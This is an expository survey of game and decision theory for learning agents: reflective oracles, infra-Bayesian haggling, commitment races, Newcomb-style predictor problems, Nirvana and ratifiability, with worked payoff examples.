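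Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle include optimal replies to beliefs about all the strategies in the same class, which gives Kalai and Lehrer's players their grain of truth. In repeated matching pennies, sufficiently impatient players end up showing each side about half the time. They randomize only when two actions are equally good, using probabilities from the oracle. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply, because some mixed strategies in this class have no deterministic counterpart of the kind he requires. Foster and Young's doesn't apply either, because the class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and the oracle can shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

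If the players don't know the game either, a Bayesian agent may never try the actions that would reveal its mistakes. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while before drawing again. Such agents converge to approximate equilibria, even in unknown games. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that they may still defect in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because that is also an equilibrium.

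All these results assume that every player uses the same oracle. In HiLo, suppose each player goes left if the oracle answers yes when asked whether the other will go left with probability greater than 1/3, and goes right otherwise. An oracle that answers yes about both players is correct, because both then go left. An oracle that answers no about both is also correct, because both then go right. A third oracle answers yes with probability 1/3, which produces the mixed equilibrium. Players who share either of the first two oracles coordinate, but if one player uses the first and the other uses the second, they go to different sides and get nothing.

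Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest that members of a common culture might have something like one. Kosoy objects that the oracle in effect fixes an equilibrium for every possible game in advance, whereas a realistic theory should include negotiation. Also, no one could build such an oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually become correct, but you can't tell how close the current guess is.

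Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies the Bayesian results to language models. Kang's agents draw one theory of the opponent from their current beliefs and play the best response to it. If two independent draws would disagree with probability D, the agent's expected payoff (on a scale from 0 to 1) is at most D lower than if it responded to its beliefs as a whole. For example, an agent that gives one theory 90% probability and another 10% loses at most 0.18. As the agents become more certain, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kang reports that simulations with language models in five games support this.

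Kang assumes the grain of truth rather than deriving it. The sampling agents must have a finite list of theories that includes the opponent's actual strategy, and the theorem excludes games such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. The theorem's conditions also seem to conflict. The opponent's actual strategy must give every action at least some fixed minimum probability after every history, but the opponent is the same kind of agent, and once it is nearly sure of its theory, it will almost never take an action that it thinks is worse. Kang also has a more general theorem that drops the minimum-probability condition but still assumes the grain of truth. Kang also shows that simpler agents, which look only one round ahead, converge to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both always defect.

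### Partial models of the other player

Kosoy was already trying to avoid the grain of truth problem before infra-Bayesianism. An agent that can't fully simulate its opponent may still notice a regularity, such as the opponent playing heads in every even round of matching pennies. Kosoy therefore proposed that agents hold "incomplete models", which are essentially the weighted credal sets of infra-Bayesianism.

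Kosoy's "Bayes-Savage" agents, named partly after the statistician Leonard Savage, use a different decision rule. They minimize their largest possible regret, which is how far they fall short of the best response to what is actually happening. Kosoy rejected maximin for these agents because it can give them no reason to favour a slot machine that has paid well so far. If the agent's set allows every possible payout rate, no machine guarantees more than the minimum.

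Minimax regret also gives a different answer in HiLo. A completely ignorant player who goes left with probability p has a regret of 2(1 − p) if the other goes left and p if the other goes right. The larger regret is smallest at p = 2/3, so the player goes left two times in three, whereas a maximin player goes left one time in three. Two minimax-regret players get 1 each on average, which is more than the 2/3 that maximin players get but half of the 2 they would each get by both going left.

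Kosoy hoped to prove that Bayes-Savage agents converge to Nash equilibria under some assumptions, but gave no proof. Infra-Bayesianism later returned to maximin. Its weighted hypotheses let an agent learn which slot machine pays better.

A researcher in a training programme under Kosoy then looked for an advantage over Bayesians in population games. Each role in the game has its own large population. In every round, one member of each population plays, and players remember only their own games. After each round, each player survives with probability γ, and a newcomer with no memories replaces anyone who dies. If γ is 0.99, players play about 100 games on average, and in the long run about 10% of them have played fewer than ten.

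The researcher proved that the populations always have at least one fixed point, a distribution of memories that reproduces itself from one round to the next. At a fixed point, a player faces the same mix of opponents in every round, so the opponents' moves are like independent tosses of a biased coin. Any player who learns to respond well to such tosses ends up playing a best response. Fixed points therefore approach Nash equilibria of the one-shot game as lifetimes get longer. In matching pennies, half the members of a population could show heads and half tails without any player randomizing.

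Bayesians do just as well here. They only need to assume that the opponent draws each move at random from the moves seen so far. That rule failed in matching pennies between two fixed players, but it works in a large population because no single player's learning affects what the others see. The result also leaves open whether populations ever reach a fixed point, and which one they would reach if there are several.

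### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops an idea of Kosoy's for players who keep meeting the same opponents. The agent knows its own payoffs but doesn't need to know anyone else's. It has a finite list of weighted hypotheses about the other players. Each hypothesis is a machine with finitely many states. For each state and each action of the agent, the machine lists the moves the others might make and the state that follows each one, but it gives no probabilities for the moves.

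"The other player copies my previous move" is one such hypothesis. The least restrictive hypothesis, called "top", has a single state and allows every move, so nothing can contradict it. Every agent has top on its list.

The value of a hypothesis is the average payoff the agent can guarantee if the hypothesis is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "the other always cooperates" has a value of 3, which the agent gets by always defecting. "The other copies my previous move" has a value of 2, which the agent gets by always cooperating. Top has a value of 1, which the agent gets by always defecting. The agent then repeats the following steps.

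1. Discard every hypothesis that the moves so far contradict.
2. Among those left, find the ones with the highest value.
3. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its weight.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until some move contradicts it.

So the agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic when choosing between them. The optimism comes from "upper confidence bound" algorithms, learning methods that try whichever option could still turn out best.

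If a hypothesis on this agent's list is true, then as the agent becomes more patient, its average payoff is provably at least the value of that hypothesis. The true hypothesis only has to allow for everything the other players do, not describe them completely, so the agent doesn't need the full grain of truth.

The proof relies on the agent's optimism. Nothing ever contradicts the true hypothesis, so the agent always acts on a hypothesis with at least as high a value. If the machine loops back to an earlier state while the agent is acting on a false hypothesis, the agent's average payoff over that loop must be about as high as the hypothesis's value. Otherwise the other players could repeat the same moves forever without contradicting the hypothesis, and the agent would get less than it could guarantee if the hypothesis were true. The agent can therefore lose out only on the limited number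 of steps between loops.

The argument works only if the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state. This excludes hypotheses such as "if I ever defect, the other player will defect forever", because the agent might defect while testing another hypothesis and permanently lose the other player's cooperation.

The guarantee may also take a very long time to mean anything. With H hypotheses of at most N states each, payoffs that differ by at most R, and a discount factor γ, the proof limits the loss to

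3HN²R(1 − γ).

For 100 hypotheses with up to 5 states in the prisoner's dilemma, the upper bound is 22,500(1 − γ). For the bound to fall to 0.1, the agent has to care about roughly the next 225,000 rounds. The agent may do much better than this in practice.

### Finding the good equilibrium

The guarantee covers a single agent. When several haggling agents meet, each can settle only if the others' behaviour happens to fit its hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* explains how "password" hypotheses might make this happen. An agent with such a hypothesis believes that if it plays a certain sequence of actions, the others will then do their part in some good outcome for as long as it does its own.

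In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is worth 3 to each player. Suppose one hunter's password is "hare, hare", while the other expects stag from the start. In round 1, the first hunter chooses hare, which contradicts the second hunter's hypothesis. The second hunter then draws a new hypothesis, with the password "hare". In round 2, both choose hare, which completes their passwords, so they choose stag in round 3. Each sees what it expected, and they hunt stag together from then on.

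The passwords only made the hunters start cooperating at various times, until they happened to start together. Neither password affected the other hunter. Hare is worth only 1, so neither hunter will settle for it while any hypothesis worth 3 is left. In the one-shot game, maximin led both hunters to choose hare. Haggling agents also use maximin within each hypothesis, but they are optimistic between hypotheses, and this leads them to the better equilibrium.

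An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* conjectures that if a game has only one such outcome, and the passwords have enough weight and sufficiently varied lengths, the agents reach that outcome with a probability that tends to 1 as their hypotheses are allowed more states. The argument treats each agent's progress as a random walk. As the limit on states rises, the number of passwords grows much faster than the number of combined positions the agents can be in, so the agents should finish at the same moment before they run out of passwords.

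### The prisoner's dilemma and the two pubs

Agents that want different outcomes have to lower their demands, hence the name "haggling". An agent's demand is the value of the hypothesis it is acting on. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents begin with hypotheses worth 3, in which the other agent lets itself be exploited. Both defect, which contradicts these hypotheses, and they move on to slightly less ambitious ones. They can't settle until their demands are low enough for both to be met at once.

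The outcome then depends on how quickly each agent's demand falls. If the agents have similar priors, they should end up near 2 each and cooperate almost all the time. If one agent has somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand falls faster and it probably gets a worse deal. For example, both agents might cooperate in three rounds out of four, with only the faster one cooperating in the fourth. The faster agent then averages 1.5 per round, and the slower one averages 2.25.

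If one agent's demand falls much faster still, that agent will probably reach top, the simple hypothesis that allows every move. It then defects forever, and both agents get 1. Holding out for more therefore helps an agent only if the other doesn't end up defecting forever.

The other example, about two friends who prefer different pubs, is the same game as the concert and the film, battle of the sexes. Both friends start by demanding 2, the payoff for going to their own favourite together. If their demands fall at the same rate, they should end up taking turns, for an average of 1.5 each. The regular cycle coordinates them as the shared coin did in the one-shot game, but they don't need to see a common signal. Completely ignorant maximin players got only 2/3 each in the one-shot game.

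Haggling may also favour obvious solutions. If three people each write the letters A, B and C in some order, and win a prize if their orders match, most will write ABC. Agents that give simpler hypotheses more weight are more likely to settle on simple outcomes like this.

All of this is conjecture except the payoff guarantee. For two players, *Infra-Bayesian haggling* conjectures that the agents end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or in a cycle where one gets only what it could have secured for itself and the other plays a best response. Even the informal argument has gaps. The agents may contradict their useful passwords by accident before their demands become compatible. If the outcome is a cycle, they also have to enter it at the same point. The analysis covers only hypotheses without probabilities, which a single unexpected move can refute.

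Kosoy, who guided the work and admits to being biased, thinks it may be an important step but says there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture about where these agents converge. The conjectures above include phrases such as "varying enough" that nobody has made precise. Kosoy calls the stable outcomes haggling equilibria, and says that a Pareto-optimal one always exists for two players but that it isn't known whether this holds for more.

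*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proves a result about rather similar agents, but it establishes much less about what they settle on. These agents face a sequence of decisions and estimate the reward they will get from each. A hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total predicted. The agent's own estimates must also not be too high on average in the long run.

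Like haggling agents, these agents take ambitious hypotheses seriously until experience counts against them, but they never stop testing hypotheses and they try to maximize only the present reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can converge to any correlated pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. In the prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include always cooperating, always defecting, and the unequal deal worth 1.5 and 2.25. The theory therefore allows cooperation but doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Haggling would narrow the range of equilibria considerably if the conjectures are right.

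### Three players

With three players, even the informal argument for good outcomes fails. In the cake game, each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each player gets 1/3.

Haggling agents start by demanding 5/12, and keep trying until two of them pair up. The third is then left with nothing. A player with an equal chance of ending up in any position can expect

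2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18,

which is less than the 1/3 that everyone would get if nobody tried to pair up. The final outcome is still Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped the third player would hurt one of the others. But all three would have been better off in advance with less ambitious hypotheses.

In another example, all three players end up with less than they could have had. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), they get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing, whatever Charlie asked for. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three begin by asking for 3 and get nothing. If their demands fall at about the same rate, Alice and Bob both come down to 2 and stop there. The players then get (2, 2, 0) instead of (3, 3, 1).

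Nothing now contradicts Alice's or Bob's hypothesis, so neither has any reason to look for another. Charlie can't change the outcome. If Charlie had come down to 1 while the others were still asking for 3, everyone, including Charlie, would have gained.

### Agents that don't toss coins

Haggling is a way to settle which equilibrium to play, but it gives the agent no reason to randomize. The agent draws its hypotheses at random, but follows a deterministic policy between draws. Once it stops changing hypotheses, it repeats a fixed cycle of actions, so an agent that goes to the concert half the time goes every other evening.

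That is fine for two friends, but it is a serious weakness in matching pennies. Top is worth 0, because it allows the opponent to show the opposite side in every round. A fair coin that the opponent can't predict would guarantee an average of 1/2. Two haggling agents might settle into taking turns winning, which also gives each 1/2. But an opponent who recognized the cycle could win every round until the agent changed its hypothesis, and then try to work out the next cycle.

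Tossing a coin wouldn't help a haggling agent by its own standards. When the agent calculates the value of a hypothesis, it allows Murphy to choose the others' moves after seeing the agent's move in the same round. As in the one-shot case, Murphy can therefore respond to the result of the toss.

The same problem affects coalitions. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* considers what a group of players could secure if outsiders couldn't predict its random choices, but rejects this as the test for when a coalition will form. Its agents follow predictable cycles, so a coalition has to be able to meet its members' demands even if outsiders coordinate their moves with its own. The post suggests that more sophisticated agents might use cryptography to hide their plans, but it doesn't describe such agents.

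Hypotheses without probabilities also make it hard to recognize an opponent who randomizes. If the other player in a prisoner's dilemma defects with probability 1/10, the closest specific hypothesis is that it cooperates nine times and then defects once, which its play will soon contradict. Only very permissive hypotheses such as top can remain consistent with its play, so the agent may defect against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time.

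### Who gives way first?

An agent that lowers its demands more slowly can get a better deal, so agents can compete through their choice of prior. Suppose the concert-lover goes to the concert every evening, regardless of what the film-lover does. The film-lover is a haggling agent with "the other always goes to the concert" on its list. This hypothesis is true and worth 1, so the proved guarantee applies, and a sufficiently patient film-lover gets an average of at least about 1. It can only get that much by going to the concert almost every evening, which gives the concert-lover close to 2. The guarantee makes haggling attractive for a learner, but it also means that others can gain by refusing to haggle.

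Suppose two people each design an agent for this game. Each can build one that haggles or a stubborn one that always goes to its favourite. The long-run average payoffs are roughly as follows, with the row agent's first.

| | Other haggles | Other is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Haggles | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Is stubborn | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one designer builds an agent that haggles, the other does best to build a stubborn one, and vice versa. There are two pure equilibria, each better for a different designer, and a mixed equilibrium in which each designer builds a stubborn agent with probability 1/3. So the designers face the mixing problem too. Haggling can't solve it for them, because they have to choose before their agents start to learn.

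Decision theorists call this a commitment race. Each side wants to commit to a tough policy before finding out what the other has done, because once it knows the other has committed, its best response is to give in. If both commit at the same time, both get nothing. An agent that lets its behaviour depend on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but they can exploit that dependence. No way of balancing responsiveness against the risk of exploitation is best against every kind of agent, so agents with different priors may balance them differently and fail to coordinate.

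One possible defence is to give in just rarely enough that stubbornness brings no advantage. If the film-lover goes to the concert with probability 0.7 each evening and otherwise goes to the film, the stubborn friend averages 1.4, less than the 1.5 they would each get by taking turns. But the film-lover then averages only 0.7, less than the 1 available from always giving in, so this policy is incompatible with the guarantee. It also works only on someone who can foresee it and who roughly agrees on what a fair deal would be. If both friends punish any arrangement that gives them less than 1.6, they will never settle, because they can't both get more than 1.5.

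## Opponents who predict the agent

A haggling agent learns what the others will do by playing against them. Some opponents instead predict what the agent will do, perhaps by simulating it, and act on that prediction before the agent moves. The agent's payoff then depends on its policy as well as its action, and decision theorists disagree about how it should choose.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, usually called Omega, has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that Omega is very rarely wrong.

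Two theories of rational choice give opposite advice. Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, sets out their formulas, which differ only in the probabilities they use. If U(A, S) is the utility of doing A when the world is in state S, then

evidential value of A = Σ P(S given A) × U(A, S),

causal value of A = Σ P(S would hold if the agent did A) × U(A, S).

Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time. The evidential value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the evidential value of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one-boxing, as it does for any accuracy above 50.05%.

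Causal decision theorists reply that nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If the box is full with probability b, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000b and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever b is. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Fusco quotes, traced the dispute to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers think "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire". Lewis and other two-boxers think that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both.

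On its own, the maximin rule leads to two-boxing. If the agent's credal set just leaves open whether the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth $0 in the worst case and two-boxing is worth $1,000. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore needs a way to represent the link between its choice and Omega's prediction.

### Nirvana

Diffractor and Vanessa represent the link as follows.

1. For each policy the agent could follow, describe an environment in which Omega has predicted that policy and filled the boxes accordingly.
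2. Add a rule to each environment that if the agent ever acts against the prediction, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary state with maximal or infinite reward.
3. Put all these environments into one set, without probabilities, and choose the policy with the highest lower expectation.

With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes:

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Lower expectation |
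|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy minimizes the agent's expected payoff, so Murphy never picks an environment in which the prediction is wrong. Only the two cells with correct predictions matter, and the agent one-boxes. If Omega fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, the lower expectations become $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same values that evidential decision theory gives. Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent that also one-boxed in a simulated version of the problem.

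The agent here acts on a belief in Nirvana, which doesn't exist. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because a good predictor is never wrong and so the agent never sees anything that conflicts with the belief. Kosoy first introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc device, but later found that a contradiction could take its place. If the agent acts against the prediction, the set of things that might happen next is empty, and the minimum over an empty set counts as infinite. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* has a milder version, in which the probability of any branch that contradicts the prediction disappears. Missing probability adds no loss, so this is equivalent to a Nirvana with the best possible payoff.

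The device also depends on the agent assuming the worst case. Diffractor points out that an agent that assumed the best case would need the opposite rule, under which it goes to hell if Omega's prediction is wrong.

### Paying after losing the toss

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs the agent $100, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

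If Nirvana is infinitely good, even a 50% chance of it is infinitely good, so the table has the same form as before.

| | Omega predicted paying | Omega predicted refusing | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $4,950 | Nirvana | $4,950 |
| Refuse on heads | Nirvana | $0 | $0 |

The agent therefore plans to pay, and the update rule makes it keep to this plan after the coin lands heads. In each environment, the heads branch keeps its weight of 1/2, and the offset records what the agent expected from tails, which is $5,000 where Omega predicted paying and $0 where Omega predicted refusing. If the agent pays, Murphy has to pick the environment where Omega predicted paying, and the agent gets −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950. If the agent refuses, Murphy picks the other environment, and the agent gets $0.

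The agent knows that it will never receive the $10,000. It pays because, if it refused, Murphy could pick the environment in which tails would have brought nothing. Prior-by-prior updating discards the offsets, so an agent that used it would compare −$100 with $0 and refuse. Kosoy called this problem "the perfect example" of why the simple rule fails. But anyone who thinks that branches that did not happen shouldn't count will see paying as a waste of $100.

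The infra-Bayesian agent disagrees with evidential decision theory even when there is only one choice to make, so it is not just an evidential agent that plans ahead. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He writes a letter claiming that either there are no termites and the owner will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. He sends the letter only if this claim is true.

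Paying doesn't get rid of termites, but evidential decision theory recommends it because an owner who gets the letter and pays has no termites. An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever the house is clean, and so loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner whose policy is to refuse. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through this case, and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as a causal decision theorist would.

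### When nobody can expose a false prediction

Nirvana deters Murphy only if, whenever the prediction is wrong, the agent has some chance of reaching a situation in which it can act against the prediction. Kosoy and Appel call the corresponding condition pseudocausality. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), one of their founding posts, defines it this way: if a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and a second policy could also have produced every history in it, the distribution must also be possible under the second policy.

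Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. If an agent refuses to pay, histories in which the coin lands heads and it refuses have a total probability of one half. An agent that pays can't produce those histories, so they don't imply anything about what is possible for it.

Parfit's hitchhiker fails the pseudocausality condition if the predictor is perfect. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to town only after predicting that it will pay on arrival. Diffractor suggests values of 0 for dying, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying. An agent that would refuse to pay may be left to die in the desert. Its behavior there is also consistent with a policy of paying, because nobody asks it for money. Pseudocausality therefore requires that the driver might also leave behind an agent that would pay, which a perfect predictor would never do.

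| | Driver predicted paying | Driver predicted refusing | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse in town | Nirvana | 0 | 0 |

An agent left in the desert can't prove the driver's prediction wrong, so Murphy can choose a false one. Both policies are therefore worth 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would get it rescued if the driver predicted correctly.

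Suppose instead that the driver makes a mistake 1% of the time, and that Nirvana is worth N. If the agent pays, it gets 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 where the driver predicted paying, and 0.01N where the driver predicted refusing. If it refuses, it gets 0.99N where the driver predicted paying, and 0.005 where the driver predicted refusing. The size of N now matters a great deal.

| Value of Nirvana | Lower expectation of paying | Lower expectation of refusing |
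|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.005 |
| Infinite | 0.396 | 0.005 |

With N = 1, the agent still pays, but it values its position at 0.01 instead of 0.396, so small changes to the problem can make it choose badly. For example, if it could instead wait for another rescuer, an option worth 0.02, it would do so and give up a policy that is really worth 0.396. An infinite N prevents this, however rarely the driver makes mistakes. N = 1 works only if the agent has a substantial chance of disproving a false prediction and can do so soon enough.

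Diffractor and Vanessa nevertheless consider a Nirvana worth 1 more elegant and closer to learning theory. Infinite rewards complicate the mathematics. An agent can't directly take a weighted average of hypotheses that contain them, so it has to remove Nirvana, combine the hypotheses, and then put Nirvana back.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes the problems the method fails on as those where the agent makes a good situation slightly worse in order to make it possible at all. In the hitchhiker's case, that means paying once it has reached town. With perfect predictors, the method has no trouble when the agent makes a bad situation worse in order to avoid it altogether. For example, in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, Omega leaves the large box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. If the agent's policy is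 to leave the $1,000 behind when the large box is empty, Omega can't show it an empty box without being wrong. The agent therefore sees a full large box, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

Kosoy told Filan about two ways to repair these failures and called both "a little hacky". One allows infinitely small probabilities. In the other, the agent sometimes does the opposite of what it intended and Omega predicts the intention, so no situation has probability 0. A third repair drops Nirvana and lists what might happen under each policy. In the hitchhiker's problem, a driver who predicts perfectly rescues payers and leaves refusers, so paying is worth 0.4 and refusing 0. Diffractor considers the problem perfectly acceptable in this form, but thinks it is much harder to build a practical algorithm for such hypotheses than for ones about an environment that responds to actions step by step.

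Kosoy has also suggested accepting pseudocausality as a condition of fairness, since any agent will fail in some environment designed to punish it. Under this condition, an environment may not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has probability 0. Kosoy wasn't sure that this was good enough, and the hitchhiker problem gives a good reason for doubt. The driver isn't trying to punish a particular kind of agent, and lenders also turn people away because of what they expect them to do later. However, real drivers and lenders make mistakes, so with an infinite Nirvana their predictions usually meet the condition. They also don't need Omega's powers to predict what people will do. At a maths camp, Diffractor saw someone try a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the subject left the small extra payoff behind, as predicted.

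### Death in Damascus

In all these problems the best policy is a definite action, so the agent has no reason to randomize. That changes in a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the agent will choose and is waiting there. If surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, either choice is worth 0.

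Now suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to choose its city. If Death can predict that the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land, Death has to wait in one city and the agent survives half the time. If Death can foresee the result, the agent always dies. The game is matching pennies again, with an opponent who knows the agent's policy. As before, the infra-Bayesian formalism doesn't assume either that the coin is predictable or that it is unpredictable, so the agent's hypothesis has to specify what Death can foresee.

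Nirvana is also the technical reason infra-Bayesian agents have no randomness of their own. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem could one-box with a built-in probability of 1/2. Whichever action Omega had predicted, the agent would have a 1/2 chance of contradicting the prediction and reaching Nirvana. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, randomizing would therefore look infinitely good, even though it only made the agent harder to predict. An agent that instead follows a coin in its environment has a definite policy, "do what the coin selects", and following it doesn't contradict a prediction of that policy.

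If the coin costs c and Death can't foresee how it lands, tossing it is worth 1/2 − c. The infra-Bayesian agent will pay up to 1/2 for the coin, since choosing either city without it is worth 0. A causal decision theorist who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city won't pay anything, because they believe going to Aleppo already gives them an even chance of survival. But Death will have predicted that choice too, so here the infra-Bayesian agent has a strict reason to randomize, and it does better than the causal decision theorist.

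### Ratifiability

Many causal decision theorists wouldn't accept this description of their view. They add Richard Jeffrey's condition of ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility given that you have decided on it. Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. If you decide on Aleppo, you expect Death to be there and would rather stay in Damascus, and vice versa. Harper combined the condition with causal decision theory and allowed mixed strategies. Deciding by a fair coin is ratifiable if Death can't foresee how it lands, because both cities then look equally good. This makes the choice stable, much like a mixed strategy in a Nash equilibrium.

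This solution fails if Death can foresee the toss. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz considers an agent that stays undecided, so that chance determines where it goes. If death is worth −10 and survival 0, Brian Skyrms's model gives indecision a value of −5, the average of the two options. But if Death foresees how the indecision will end, the agent is certain to die, so indecision is really worth −10. An undecided agent still thinks each city has an even chance of being safe, so it would prefer to decide on either. Once it decides, it wants to change its mind. Neither indecision nor a decision is stable, and Schwarz isn't sure what such an agent should do.

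A reader of Schwarz's post objected that indecision isn't an option you can choose. If we count only the two cities as options, dividing probability equally between them is an equilibrium after all. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option, but thinks a theory that recommends it must still count its disadvantages, including how a predictor will respond to it.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the dilemma because they don't require stability. Suppose Death predicts a firm decision correctly 60% of the time but always foresees the result of a coin flip. Choosing either city is then worth 0.4 and flipping a coin is worth 0, so the agent chooses a city. It will then know that the other city would have given it a 60% chance of survival, but this would be true whichever city it chose.

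In another of Schwarz's examples, the god Dionysos predicts which of three cities the agent will visit. If he predicts Aleppo or Damascus, he meets the agent there, which is mildly unpleasant and worth −1. If he predicts Homs, he releases a gas that makes the other two cities worth −25. Another god will torture the agent in Homs, where its expected payoff is −20 if Dionysos has predicted its choice. Homs is the only ratifiable city, because it is the best place to be if Dionysos expects the agent there. An infra-Bayesian agent that takes Dionysos to be a perfect predictor compares −1, −1 and −20, and stays away from Homs. The arithmetic seems right to me and the advice seems hard to give up, though Schwarz takes seriously the view that a rational person would go to Homs.

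One-boxing isn't ratifiable either. An agent that has decided to one-box is confident that the opaque box is full, and would expect $1,000 more from taking both. This matters for machine learning because of a result by Bell and others, cited by Aryal and colleagues. When the environment responds to an agent's policy, an agent that learns the value of each action can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Suppose Omega knows only the agent's probabilities, and fills the opaque box with the probability that the agent one-boxes. However often the agent one-boxes, the rounds in which it two-boxes bring in $1,000 more on average. The agent therefore shifts towards two-boxing until the box is always empty.

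Decision theorists also disagree about whether a predictor may punish an agent for randomizing, for example by leaving every box empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin. Some think this is unfair because it penalizes how the agent decides, not what it does. If the predictor can only sample the agent's choices a limited number of times, the expected payoffs change smoothly with the agent's probabilities, and some mixture is always ratifiable. Others think that choosing probabilities is behaviour like any other, and that people can often tell when someone is tossing a coin. The infra-Bayesian formalism fits the second view, since using a coin is an action that an environment can respond to like any other.

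### Is imprecision doing the work?

An ordinary Bayesian can also one-box and pay the mugger by following updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. Before it observes anything, the agent picks the whole policy with the highest expected value, and then follows it. This requires neither credal sets nor Murphy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that an infra-Bayesian agent that considers only one policy-dependent environment chooses exactly as updateless decision theory recommends. With several such environments, the infra-Bayesian agent picks the policy whose worst expected value among them is highest. So in Newcomb's problem with a known predictor, the agent gets the million because it chooses between policies, and the set of environments with Nirvana is a way of encoding that choice.

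Imprecision affects the agent's choice when it doesn't know how accurate the predictor is, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the agent knows only that Omega's accuracy is between 1% and 100%. One-boxing brings at least $10,000 on average (at 1% accuracy), and two-boxing at least $1,000 (at 100% accuracy). The agent therefore one-boxes, even though two-boxing would bring $991,000 on average if Omega's accuracy were 1%. An updateless Bayesian would one-box only if it expected an accuracy above 50.05%.

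Kosoy argues in defence that infra-Bayesianism explains how an agent could come to behave this way. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had given updateless decision theory a complete mathematical definition before. The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe what the agent will observe after each action, and don't allow for a predictor that responds to its policy. An infra-Bayesian learner can leave the prediction unspecified and treat a false prediction as impossible. Kosoy sees predictors as a special case of the realizability problem, because an agent can't fully model something that is modelling it.

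Such an agent doesn't need to be told that it is in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy says that if it faces a pseudocausal problem repeatedly, and its prior gives the right hypothesis some weight, its payoff will converge to that of the best policy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* makes the same point in terms of regret, which an agent with this hypothesis can keep low only by converging to one-boxing.

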